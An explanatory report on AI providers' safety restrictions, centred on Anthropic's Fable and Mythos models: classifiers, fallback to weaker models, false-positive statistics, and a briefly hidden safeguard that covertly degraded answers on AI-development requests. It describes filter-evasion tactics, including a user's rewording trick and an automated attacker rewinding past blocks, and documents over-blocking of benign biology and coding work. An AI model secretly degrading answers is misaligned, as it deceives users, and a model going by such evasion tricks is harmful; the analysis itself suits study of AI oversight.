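# AI safety restrictions and developer trust

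## What do AI companies restrict, and what do developers rely on?

AI safety restrictions are limits that companies place on the use of their AI models to prevent serious harm. They govern who may use a model, for what work, through which software and on what conditions. The company that makes the model is the provider. A person or organization that builds software or does research on another company's model is a developer. Developers usually have no copy of the model. Their software sends each request to the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API) and receives an answer, and the provider bills for the amount of text sent in both directions.

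This is convenient for developers, but the provider can change the model, the price or the rules overnight, which affects every product that runs on the API. The makers of the most capable models increasingly use this power to limit access, and they give safety as a main reason.

### What a developer needs from a provider

Suppose a ten-person firm sells hospitals a service that checks the code behind their booking and records systems for flaws an intruder could use. The firm wrote the service's software and answers to the hospitals, but the model that reads the code belongs to a provider. Looking for flaws is dual-use work, meaning that it can be used to protect or to harm. A defender who wants to fix a flaw may send exactly the same request as an attacker. So this firm will run into restrictions long before a firm that sorts invoices does, even though it has done nothing wrong.

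A firm that builds on a provider's models first needs to know which one answers its requests. When a request looks dangerous, some providers send it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. This is usually called fallback, though OpenAI calls it rerouting. If it happens without notice, the firm may tell a hospital that its records system is sound based on a check by a model the firm didn't choose.

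The firm also needs to know in advance what it may ask the model to do and how much warning it will get if that changes, because a contract it signs in March may run through the winter.

Developers also rely on the provider to treat its customers fairly. If a competitor of the same size, doing the same work, gets a less restricted model, a firm loses business for a reason it can neither see nor fix. The provider can still treat customers differently, since a company that runs a power grid may have a better case for early access than a ten-person firm with a hospital product. But it should base any difference on a reason it is willing to state.

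The firm also needs a way to appeal when a block is wrong. Any filter will sometimes stop a harmless request (a false positive), so someone at the provider must be able to review the case and reverse the decision.

Developer trust here means a developer's willingness to depend on a provider because it expects to know which model will answer its requests, to know the rules beforehand, to be treated the same as others in its position, and to have its case heard if the provider blocks it. This is separate from liking the company. A developer can find a provider arrogant and still run its whole product on that provider's API, because the provider gives notice of changes and answers complaints. Engineers who love a model may still keep a second supplier on standby because of how the provider handled its last rule change. Trust doesn't require leniency either. The hospital firm can plan around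 a provider's refusal to help anyone write attack code if the provider announces that rule and keeps to it, but it can't plan around a more permissive provider's shifting rules.

### Five kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in what sets them off.

- By topic. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. Claude Fable, the general-release version of the strongest model that the American company Anthropic sells, has them for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but still bars dual-use work such as virology, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported.
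- By person. Identity verification means checking who a developer is, by official ID, a selfie or company records. It often guards the door to a trusted access program, a scheme that gives vetted people or organizations a model with fewer restrictions. Claude Mythos, Anthropic's less restricted version, goes only to vetted organizations, according to the product page Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.
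- By software. A developer normally identifies itself with an API key and pays by volume. Someone on a flat-rate plan has a subscription token instead, which the provider issues through a login standard called OAuth. A provider can accept that token from its own apps and refuse it from a third-party client, meaning software by somebody else through which people use the model (for coding tools, the common word is harness).
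- By place or ownership. In September 2026 R&D World, a trade magazine, reported that Anthropic had begun giving selected US organizations access to Mythos for life sciences, by invitation. A rule of this kind can also turn on who owns the developer's company.
- By time. Anthropic gave the first model of this class to a small group of security organizations in April 2026, and a version with strong safeguards to everyone in June. Withdrawal belongs here too.

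Several of these restrictions can apply to one request, and developers can do much more about some than others. The hospital firm can reword a request that a classifier stopped, or switch from a subscription token to an API key and pay more, but it can do very little about restrictions based on the country it is in.

### Why providers restrict

Anthropic explained its restrictions when it launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, starting with cybersecurity. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and they can also carry out other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines. Anthropic therefore made its classifiers cover offensive work broadly, not only exploit writing. It also expected attackers with money at stake to keep looking for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards.

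AI-assisted attacks have since become common enough for governments to issue warnings. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers now use AI agents to run software that security teams had built to test their own defences. On December 5, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure sectors around the world, including government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that the FBI did not identify the attackers.

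These warnings are good evidence that the danger is real, but weaker evidence that restricting the best models will contain it. According to the NCSC, the attackers rely on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A provider's classifiers can't prevent misuse of a model that somebody else has published. But resellers sell access that came from a provider, which gives providers a reason to find out who their customers are.

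Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but by June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough. It reported testing its models on unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the request alone may not reveal whether a researcher has a harmless virus or a dangerous one in mind.

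The third reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Anthropic said it had found large-scale attempts to do this to Claude on behalf of competitors in authoritarian countries, and argued that the copies could circulate without safeguards. This is a safety argument, but a company would want to stop rivals from copying its product even if it had no interest in safety.

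Some restrictions start with a government. In June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they came back on July 1 with a new classifier that stops the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

These reasons don't determine how much to block. A provider that wants to miss very few dangerous requests has to block many that are probably harmless, and this deliberate extra blocking is its safety margin. Anthropic openly chose a wide margin for Fable, which it wanted to release quickly, and called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal".

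### Structured access

Nearly all of this depends on the provider keeping the model on its own machines. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this practice and developed a theory of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, and it needs two kinds of controls. Use controls prevent harmful use. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building a copy of it.

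Companies can build use controls into the software or into the procedures around it. A company that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a crude method, or vet its users and turn away those who want diagnoses. Shevlane compared this approach to that of laboratories that print DNA to order, which sell the service widely but keep the machine and screen the orders.

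An early example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (such as pulling keywords out of a passage), those it forbade (such as spam) and those it judged case by case (such as social media posts). It could monitor for violations, cut off violators and change the rules as it learned. Its documentation at the time discouraged developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, though a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably pass. Within a year of Shevlane's chapter, OpenAI had released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT. A provider that enforces rules on its own servers can loosen them as easily as tighten them, without giving developers a say.

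Shevlane argued that AI companies cannot publish a model and hold back only the dangerous part, because no such part exists. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so anyone who has the whole file has the whole tool. Microsoft researchers once tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users found substitute code online and got the full chatbot, while the rest could not use it at all.

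Structured access is therefore impossible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the provider's permission. The provider cannot require a login, read the requests or divert them. Users can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals and share the result. If the release proves to be a mistake, nobody can recall it. Shevlane listed ways to lock a model that runs on a customer's hardware, such as encrypting it so that it performs well only with a secret key, or making it so sensitive that any change ruins its performance. But Shevlane called the effort "an uphill struggle", and an ordinary open-weight release has no such locks.

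Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power. A company that sells access may be a poor judge of who should have it, and may not be accountable to anyone for its decisions. One reply was that publishing a model does not distribute power in the sense that matters, because each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say in how others use it. That is true, but it does little to help the hospital firm, which would accept rules if it could see them and appeal against them. The better reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. So far this has happened only in part. The US government has had some influence over who gets Mythos, but Anthropic runs the application process. This concern about accountability is why developers need even treatment and a hearing.

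### One model under two names

Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold one underlying model in two versions: Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is available to vetted users. The split grew out of Project Glasswing. In April, Anthropic used that program to give Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. At that point, Anthropic had no safeguards it considered strong enough for the public. It later released Fable 5 to the public, and the Glasswing partners moved to Mythos 5.

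A model with "fewer safeguards" still has some. At the June launch, the security partners got a model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a program for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

Version 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presented it partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that they are still the same underlying model. Organizations apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a developer cannot get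 Mythos just by paying more.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also perform alike on most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. The difference is drastic in security work. When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations on Fable 5 in June, with the classifiers set to block and no fallback, the model made no progress on the tasks. The hospital firm's whole business is in the area where the versions differ, so an average over all customers would not reflect how much the difference affects it.

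Most of Anthropic's own applications automatically send flagged cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to set up the fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Both versions also come with the condition that the provider stores requests and answers, for 30 days by default. Anthropic says this is to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many separate requests. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores nothing. For them, Anthropic is preparing a system that runs the automated monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible customers can keep their existing terms.

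## How do safety filters work, and how often do they stop legitimate work?

A safety filter works on the text of a conversation and usually has no information about the person behind it, so it can't tell the hospital firm from an intruder who sends the same words. A popular model handles so many requests that even a filter with a small error rate stops many people who meant no harm.

### One request, step by step

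The cybersecurity filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. First, a probe screens all traffic for conversations that seem to concern cybersecurity by examining the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Those conversations then go to a second classifier, a language model that Anthropic trained for the job. The filter uses both results to determine whether to block.

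To train this filter, Anthropic gathered examples of harmful exchanges, reworked them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because they allow large-scale misuse.

Written rules set out what a safety filter should block. Anthropic calls the rules for its biology classifier the classifier's constitution. When it revised them in the summer of 2026, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Because the classifier learns the rules from training examples, a developer who has read them carefully can still run into an unexpected block.

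Anthropic published its cybersecurity rules in July 2026, sorted into four groups:

- Prohibited use includes ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for hiding from security software. The classifiers should block all of it, even though defenders do some of these things too.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to see whether it holds), writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Anthropic blocks this work until it has better ways to limit it to people it knows to be legitimate.
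- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly reachable systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Many of these requests pass, but the classifiers still block "a large fraction".
- Benign use includes debugging, secure coding, installing patches and investigating an attack after the fact. The classifiers are not meant to block it, though they sometimes do.

Under these rules, the hospital firm's request counted as low-risk if the flaw in the booking system was ordinary, and as high-risk if it was so subtle that only the best models would find it. The firm couldn't know which kind of flaw it was before the model had examined the system.

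Anthropic adopted a more practical rule with Fable 5.1 in September. The model may now search source code for flaws, but not compiled programs, the machine-readable form that most software buyers receive. Attackers more often have only the compiled version. A developer can at least tell which version it has. The firm can check the hospital's booking system if the hospital wrote it, but the filter blocks the same check if the hospital bought the system from a vendor that keeps its source code private.

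Content the developer never typed can also trigger a block. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files, saved memory and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A server log containing traces of an old attack might be enough to trigger it. The filter also checks the model's output, so it can block an answer partway through.

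### What the developer's software receives

When the classifier blocks a request, the software gets a response that looks much like an ordinary answer. According to *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's API documentation, a refusal arrives with the web status code 200, which means success. One field gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped, another usually names the policy area, and the space for the answer is empty.

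A program that checks only whether the request went through will therefore mistake a refusal for an answer. At the hospital firm, an empty reply could turn into a report that lists no flaws. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for customers who get the model through Amazon's cloud, warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. It advises developers to handle refusals as a primary response path, which means writing the code for a refusal as carefully as the code for an answer. If a response is blocked partway through, developers should discard any text already received.

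The documentation lists five labels for a block:

| Label | What sets it off | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Possible help with malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Possible help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Possible help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Asking the model to write out its internal reasoning | Yes |
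| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

The charges are meant to make large-scale probing of the filter expensive. Anthropic applies them where it measures few false positives, but the documentation doesn't give the rates. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the filter pays for an empty reply. Developers can also trigger the reasoning label by accident. Many prompts include an instruction to fill in a "reasoning" field before answering, and the filter can flag this as an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. No other model takes over in that case, so the developer has to find and change the wording that triggered the filter.

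For most other blocks, developers can turn on a fallback to another model. They can let Anthropic choose the replacement or list up to three models themselves, which the API tries in order. Listing them is more work, but it lets the hospital firm test the weaker model beforehand and decide whether its results are good enough to sell. The response names the model that answered, marks where one model took over from another and lists every attempt. If the replacement model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

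For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model that took over. This saves the developer from paying for the same block repeatedly, but it also means that one false positive can downgrade many later replies. These replies carry no handoff marker, because no model declined those requests. They do include the name of the model that answered, so the firm should record that name with every reply.

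Anthropic's own apps behave similarly. They notify the user of the switch, then stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user does switch back, the request that triggered the filter is still in the conversation and may trigger it again.

### The safety margin

Anthropic creates a safety margin by blocking requests well short of real danger, so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that requests within this margin are "likely benign", and that the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

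A wide margin catches more dangerous requests and also makes jailbreaks less harmful. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior, and if the blocked requests nearest the filter's threshold are harmless, a jailbreak that gets just past it gives the attacker very little.

Anthropic says this was true of the jailbreak that led to the export controls in June 2026. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to point out software flaws that it should have declined to look for, but in Anthropic's tests, much weaker models found the same flaws. If the authorities treat a breach of the margin like a breach of what it protects, the margin gives a provider less room for error than the theory suggests.

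Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude filter that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Legitimate biology can resemble dangerous work, since makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and Anthropic feared that a mistake could be catastrophic. Waiting for a better filter would have meant withholding the model from everyone for what Anthropic estimated to be weeks or months.

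This is a good argument, but it only justifies a temporary measure. A biology student who got an answer from the weaker model in June was no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing, and programmers and accountants got the new model early. The rewritten filter followed on August 6, about two months after launch, which fits the estimate. But dual-use work stayed off limits after the rewrite, and Anthropic advised against using Fable for professional biology research or drug development. A more precise filter would not give people in those fields access, so they need another route, such as a program for vetted users.

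### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has released several figures on how often its filters are triggered. They measure different things, and none is a plain false-positive rate.

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions include both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so mistaken ones affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a session can be a single question or a day's work, and the average combines users in very different fields, such as poets and virologists, whose rates may differ.

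Anthropic also tested how well the filter stopped harmful use. Fable 5 made no progress in the June cyber evaluations, but those involved no attempt to evade the filter. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported on a harder test, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a task and could rewind whenever the filter stopped it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. That is a large improvement, though Anthropic noted that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

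In July, Anthropic added a classifier to stop the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. The change made the launch figure out of date after three weeks. The new classifier's reported catch rate of over 99% applies only to the one technique in the Amazon report, not to all dangerous requests.

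The 85% cut in biology blocks that Anthropic announced in August comes from its own testing, and nobody outside the company knows the baseline. If nearly every biology question fell back at launch and people kept asking the same mix of questions, about one in seven would still fall back. In September, Anthropic described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, working biologists can't use the figure to estimate how often their own requests will be blocked. Neither announcement gives the rate at which the classifier misses dangerous requests. In August, Anthropic said the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions, which could mean a wide range of rates.

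In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Elsewhere in the announcement it claimed 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the drop more cautiously, as one that "some users" could see. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code. Those requests stopped setting off the filter, whether or not it had become better at distinguishing legitimate users from attackers. The policy change may be the year's most useful one for the hospital firm, but it reveals little about how accurate the filter is.

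In the system card, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block". The filter is meant to block drug design, so a chemist who asks Fable for help with a new heart drug and gets a weaker model doesn't count as a false positive, though the chemist would disagree. This definition may help explain how biology went from almost completely blocked in June to one of the categories with the fewest false positives in September. The filter became more precise, but the false positive figure also leaves out many harmless researchers.

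The system card has better evidence on coding. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, used an AI grader to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and compared how often each model's filter blocked them. Fable 5.1's filter blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. This comparison is fairer than any of the percentages in the announcements because it uses real requests and the same sample for each filter. Its weakness is that Anthropic's own grader decided which sessions were defensive.

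According to the same document, Sonnet 5's looser filter disrupted defenders less than Fable 5.1's, but it also let through some of the forbidden searches for flaws in compiled programs. Fable 5.1's filter caught every harmful example in Anthropic's main coverage test. That is reassuring, but it also means the test is now too easy to show whether Anthropic could narrow the margin without missing anything. Tests of this kind also can't measure the miss rate in real use, where attackers try to look like ordinary users.

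The help page gives no rate for Fable 5.2, which was released in November. It says the model can assist with routine cybersecurity tasks but that users "should expect high fallback rates".

### Why most flags are wrong

If dangerous people are rare, most of the people that even a very accurate filter stops will be harmless. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The filter catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

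- It flags 99 malicious sessions and misses one.
- It flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, which is about 10,000.
- Of roughly 10,100 flags in total, 99 are right, or about 1 in 100.

Now suppose the provider cuts false positives by 60% and still catches 99% of the malicious sessions. The filter then flags and interrupts about 4,000 harmless sessions instead of 10,000, but still only about 1 flag in 40 is right. For half the flags to be right, false positives would have to fall from the original 10,000 to about 100.

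If a single malicious session could lead to an attack on a hospital, it may still be worth sending a hundred harmless sessions to a slightly weaker model to catch it. But a flag is very poor evidence that a user is malicious. In this example, a provider that suspended accounts after one flag would punish about a hundred innocent customers for every guilty one.

The example also shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose the change that removed 60% of the false positives also lowered the share of malicious sessions caught from 99% to 95%, so that five in every 100 got through instead of one. A provider could truthfully announce 60% fewer false positives whether or not the catch rate fell, and customers and the public couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or only become looser.

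### Who gets the false positives

The 1% in the example is an average, and false positives aren't spread evenly across users. Suppose that security and biology workers account for 20,000 of the million sessions, and that 90% of the false positives occur in those sessions. Then the filter wrongly flags 9,000 of their sessions, or 45%. Everyone else sees a false positive in about one session in a thousand, so they can easily miss the problem.

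If a specialist opens five sessions a day and the flags fall at random, only about one day in twenty passes without an interruption. Cutting false positives by 60% would lower the specialists' rate to 18% of sessions and leave a little more than one day in three uninterrupted. Specialists would notice the improvement, but their complaints would still be justified because most days would include an interruption.

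Tests of Fable 5 in June also found that blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how an anonymous tester sent the model 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine, but none of the 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

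The 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose, and a different mix could have produced almost any number. With only 15 questions per subject, a subject where all 15 were blocked could have a true block rate of around 80%, even if the questions were typical. The pattern is still hard to explain by chance, and it fits Anthropic's account that almost all biology was blocked at launch.

The filter blocked fewer virology questions (11 of 15) than high-school biology ones, although virology is much closer to the danger the filter is meant to prevent. It blocked none of the 15 questions on computer security. Anthropic's training method may explain why, since it concentrated on long tasks in which the model acts. A security consultant's work resembles those tasks, but a textbook question about encryption does not. A student of computer security might therefore never trigger the filter, even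 though a practitioner triggers it every day.

Blocks also disrupt automated work more than chat, because a person can rephrase a blocked question, while a program running overnight can't unless its developer planned for it. In the tester's setup, a block appeared as an error message saying that the request seemed to violate Anthropic's usage policy, and the tester warned that one such error could halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. Constantin reported that some users had sessions stop in the middle of a task because of harmless requests.

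### What filters do to benchmark scores

Many developers choose a model by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. A safety filter makes these scores hard to interpret, because a different model may answer some of the questions and others may go unanswered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected several independent testers' experiences with Fable 5.

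Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever the filter blocked and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures barely changed the overall score, which fell from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the right answer to more than a third of the questions. A laboratory that chose Fable 5 for its 93% score would have paid for a top model but received many of its science answers from Opus 4.8, an older model.

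If a developer's software has the fallback turned on, the blended score is a fair guide to the answers it will get. If not, the lower score is more accurate. A third score, measured without any filter, applies to a model that most developers can't access.

Other testers had similar problems. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on ten tests, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks and ranked Fable 5 first with those answers included. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, the filter triggered on about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over, although the interrupted tasks may also have been harder. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log, which the testers had to search to find out which model had done the work.

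The safety filter also affected Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1. On one test of computer use, Anthropic gave the model zero for every task that triggered the filter. On most other tests, a weaker model finished those tasks, which Anthropic said probably lowered the scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so the filter is the most likely reason for the gap of about five points.

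Testing tools have started to account for blocked requests. UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, offers researchers a tool that labels these requests as blocked and lets testers choose whether another model should take over. Testers can then publish scores with and without the second model. But Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time without changing the model or its name, as it did in July and August, so a developer who relies on a score also needs to know the date of the test.

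## Can a restriction be hidden from the developers it affects?

A developer who runs into a cybersecurity or biology filter can tell, because the response is empty or shows another model's name. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had one safeguard that gave no such sign. It made the model less useful to people building advanced AI models, and Anthropic planned not to tell them when this happened. The company dropped the plan a day later, after many people protested. But it had serious reasons for the plan, and other providers may be tempted to try the same thing for those reasons.

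### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of Fable 5's 319-page system card, which describes the model's tests and protections. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but the software blogger Willison (2026) quoted the original on June 10. The safeguard applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude). Anthropic's examples were systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), software that spreads training across many machines, and the design of AI chips.

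A flagged cybersecurity question went to a weaker model and the user got a notice, but a flagged question about building AI models stayed with Fable 5, which answered it less well than it could have. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the request before the model processed it, shifting the model's internal activity while it ran, or attaching a small set of extra trained weights that altered its behavior. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

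A user could therefore know that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable 5 might speed up other companies' work on equally risky models that lacked comparable safeguards, though it admitted it didn't know how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, but terms do little to stop people who are willing to break them.

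Weakening a model while it runs can also have side effects. In the revised system card, Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and behavior that looked like distress. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress. A user who saw one of the early failures would probably have taken it for an ordinary malfunction.

### Protest and reversal

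The criticism began within hours. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) described developing a small travel app and training models to rank its search results. A few years ago only AI laboratories did this kind of work, and Anthropic had drawn no clear line between ordinary product development and frontier research. If Claude gave bad advice on the ranking models, Ready couldn't tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem had no solution or a hidden policy had taken effect.

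In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to run its visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even though they were frustrating. But Lambert called a model that secretly became less intelligent "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't simply built another classifier to send AI research requests to a weaker model.

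Others worried about research in the public interest. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included some AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Some also suspected that the safeguard's real purpose was to protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

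Late on Wednesday, June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and users would see this every time. Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. This was essentially the policy Lambert had asked for. Anthropic published a revised system card on June 11.

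The change didn't satisfy everyone. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. The newsletter The Batch agreed in *Behold Mythos!*, arguing that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose. Lambert praised the quick response but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The argument for concealment

When Anthropic reversed its decision to hide the safeguard, it explained its original reasoning. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to catch many different wordings. That takes time to develop and leads to more false positives. A hidden safeguard doesn't give people this feedback, so it can be narrower. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and interrupt very few people, and hiding the safeguard seemed to allow both.

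Suppose a filter catches 70% (an invented figure) of the possible wordings of a forbidden request. An attacker who tries ten wordings has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter is visible, the attacker knows which wording worked and can use it again. If it is hidden, the attacker gets ten plausible answers and has to work out which are sound.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi collected some examples of users adapting to visible filters. One user claimed that Fable would help with research into the inner workings of AI models as long as the request kept mentioning safety and never contained the word "improve". The user may have been joking, but visible filters have to withstand this kind of trick.

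Anthropic was right that notices make a filter easier to evade, but it is less clear that secrecy would have worked against the people Anthropic was most worried about. A rival laboratory can run the code that Claude writes, measure how well the resulting model trains and compare the results with those from another assistant's code. These tests cost money, so the hidden safeguard would have slowed the laboratory down. But a doctoral student who can afford only one training run might never find out that the advice was bad, so the safeguard could have misled that student for longer than it misled a competitor.

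The extra false positives may also have been temporary. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that harmless requests would trigger it more often until the classifiers improved. Anthropic now charges for blocked requests in this category, which it does only where it measures few false positives. This suggests that a visible filter can become reasonably precise.

thezvi also pointed out that every AI company suppresses some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, because training makes certain responses less likely. This is true, but training changes the model for everyone. If it makes a model bad at chemistry, anyone who tests the model on chemistry can discover the weakness and choose another one. The Fable 5 safeguard would have taken effect only on certain requests, so a developer could have tested the model, found it excellent and then received worse answers in the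 work that mattered.

### When every weak answer is suspect

Ready objected that a user who can't see an intervention can't trust any weak answer. The strength of this objection depends on how often the intervention affects that user. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose 20% of Fable's answers to hard research questions are weak for ordinary reasons, such as a vague prompt or a mistake by the model. Suppose also that the safeguard secretly weakens 10% of one researcher's requests, and that every answer to those requests is weak. Out of 1,000 answers:

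- The safeguard weakens 100.
- Of the other 900, 20% are weak anyway, which makes 180.
- The researcher sees 280 weak answers, and 100 of them, or about 36%, come from requests that the safeguard weakened.

About 20 of those 100 answers would have been poor even without the safeguard, but the researcher can't tell which. When Fable gives a poor answer, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the safeguard was active.

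At Anthropic's average of 0.03%, by contrast, the safeguard weakens 300 out of a million answers, while about 200,000 others are weak for ordinary reasons. Only about 0.15% of the weak answers, or 1 in 670, involve the safeguard, so a hidden policy is very unlikely to explain a typical user's bad answer.

Anthropic's estimate also allows a guess at how often a researcher in the affected group would have had a request weakened. If the safeguard affected exactly 0.1% of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, they accounted for 0.1% of all requests. The weakened requests, at 0.03% of all traffic, would then be 30% of theirs. If they sent ten times the average amount, the share would be 3%.

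| Whose requests | Share secretly weakened | Share of weak answers that involve the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| All users together | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Affected organizations with ten times the average traffic | 3% | 13% |
| Affected organizations with three times the average traffic | 10% | 36% |
| Affected organizations with average traffic | 30% | 68% |

The objection is therefore strong for the small group who train large models or build the systems for training them, including academics, open-model developers and small infrastructure companies. They would have had to check every important answer by other means, which removes much of the reason to pay for the best model. Nearly everyone else, such as a programmer working on an online shop, would have lost almost nothing.

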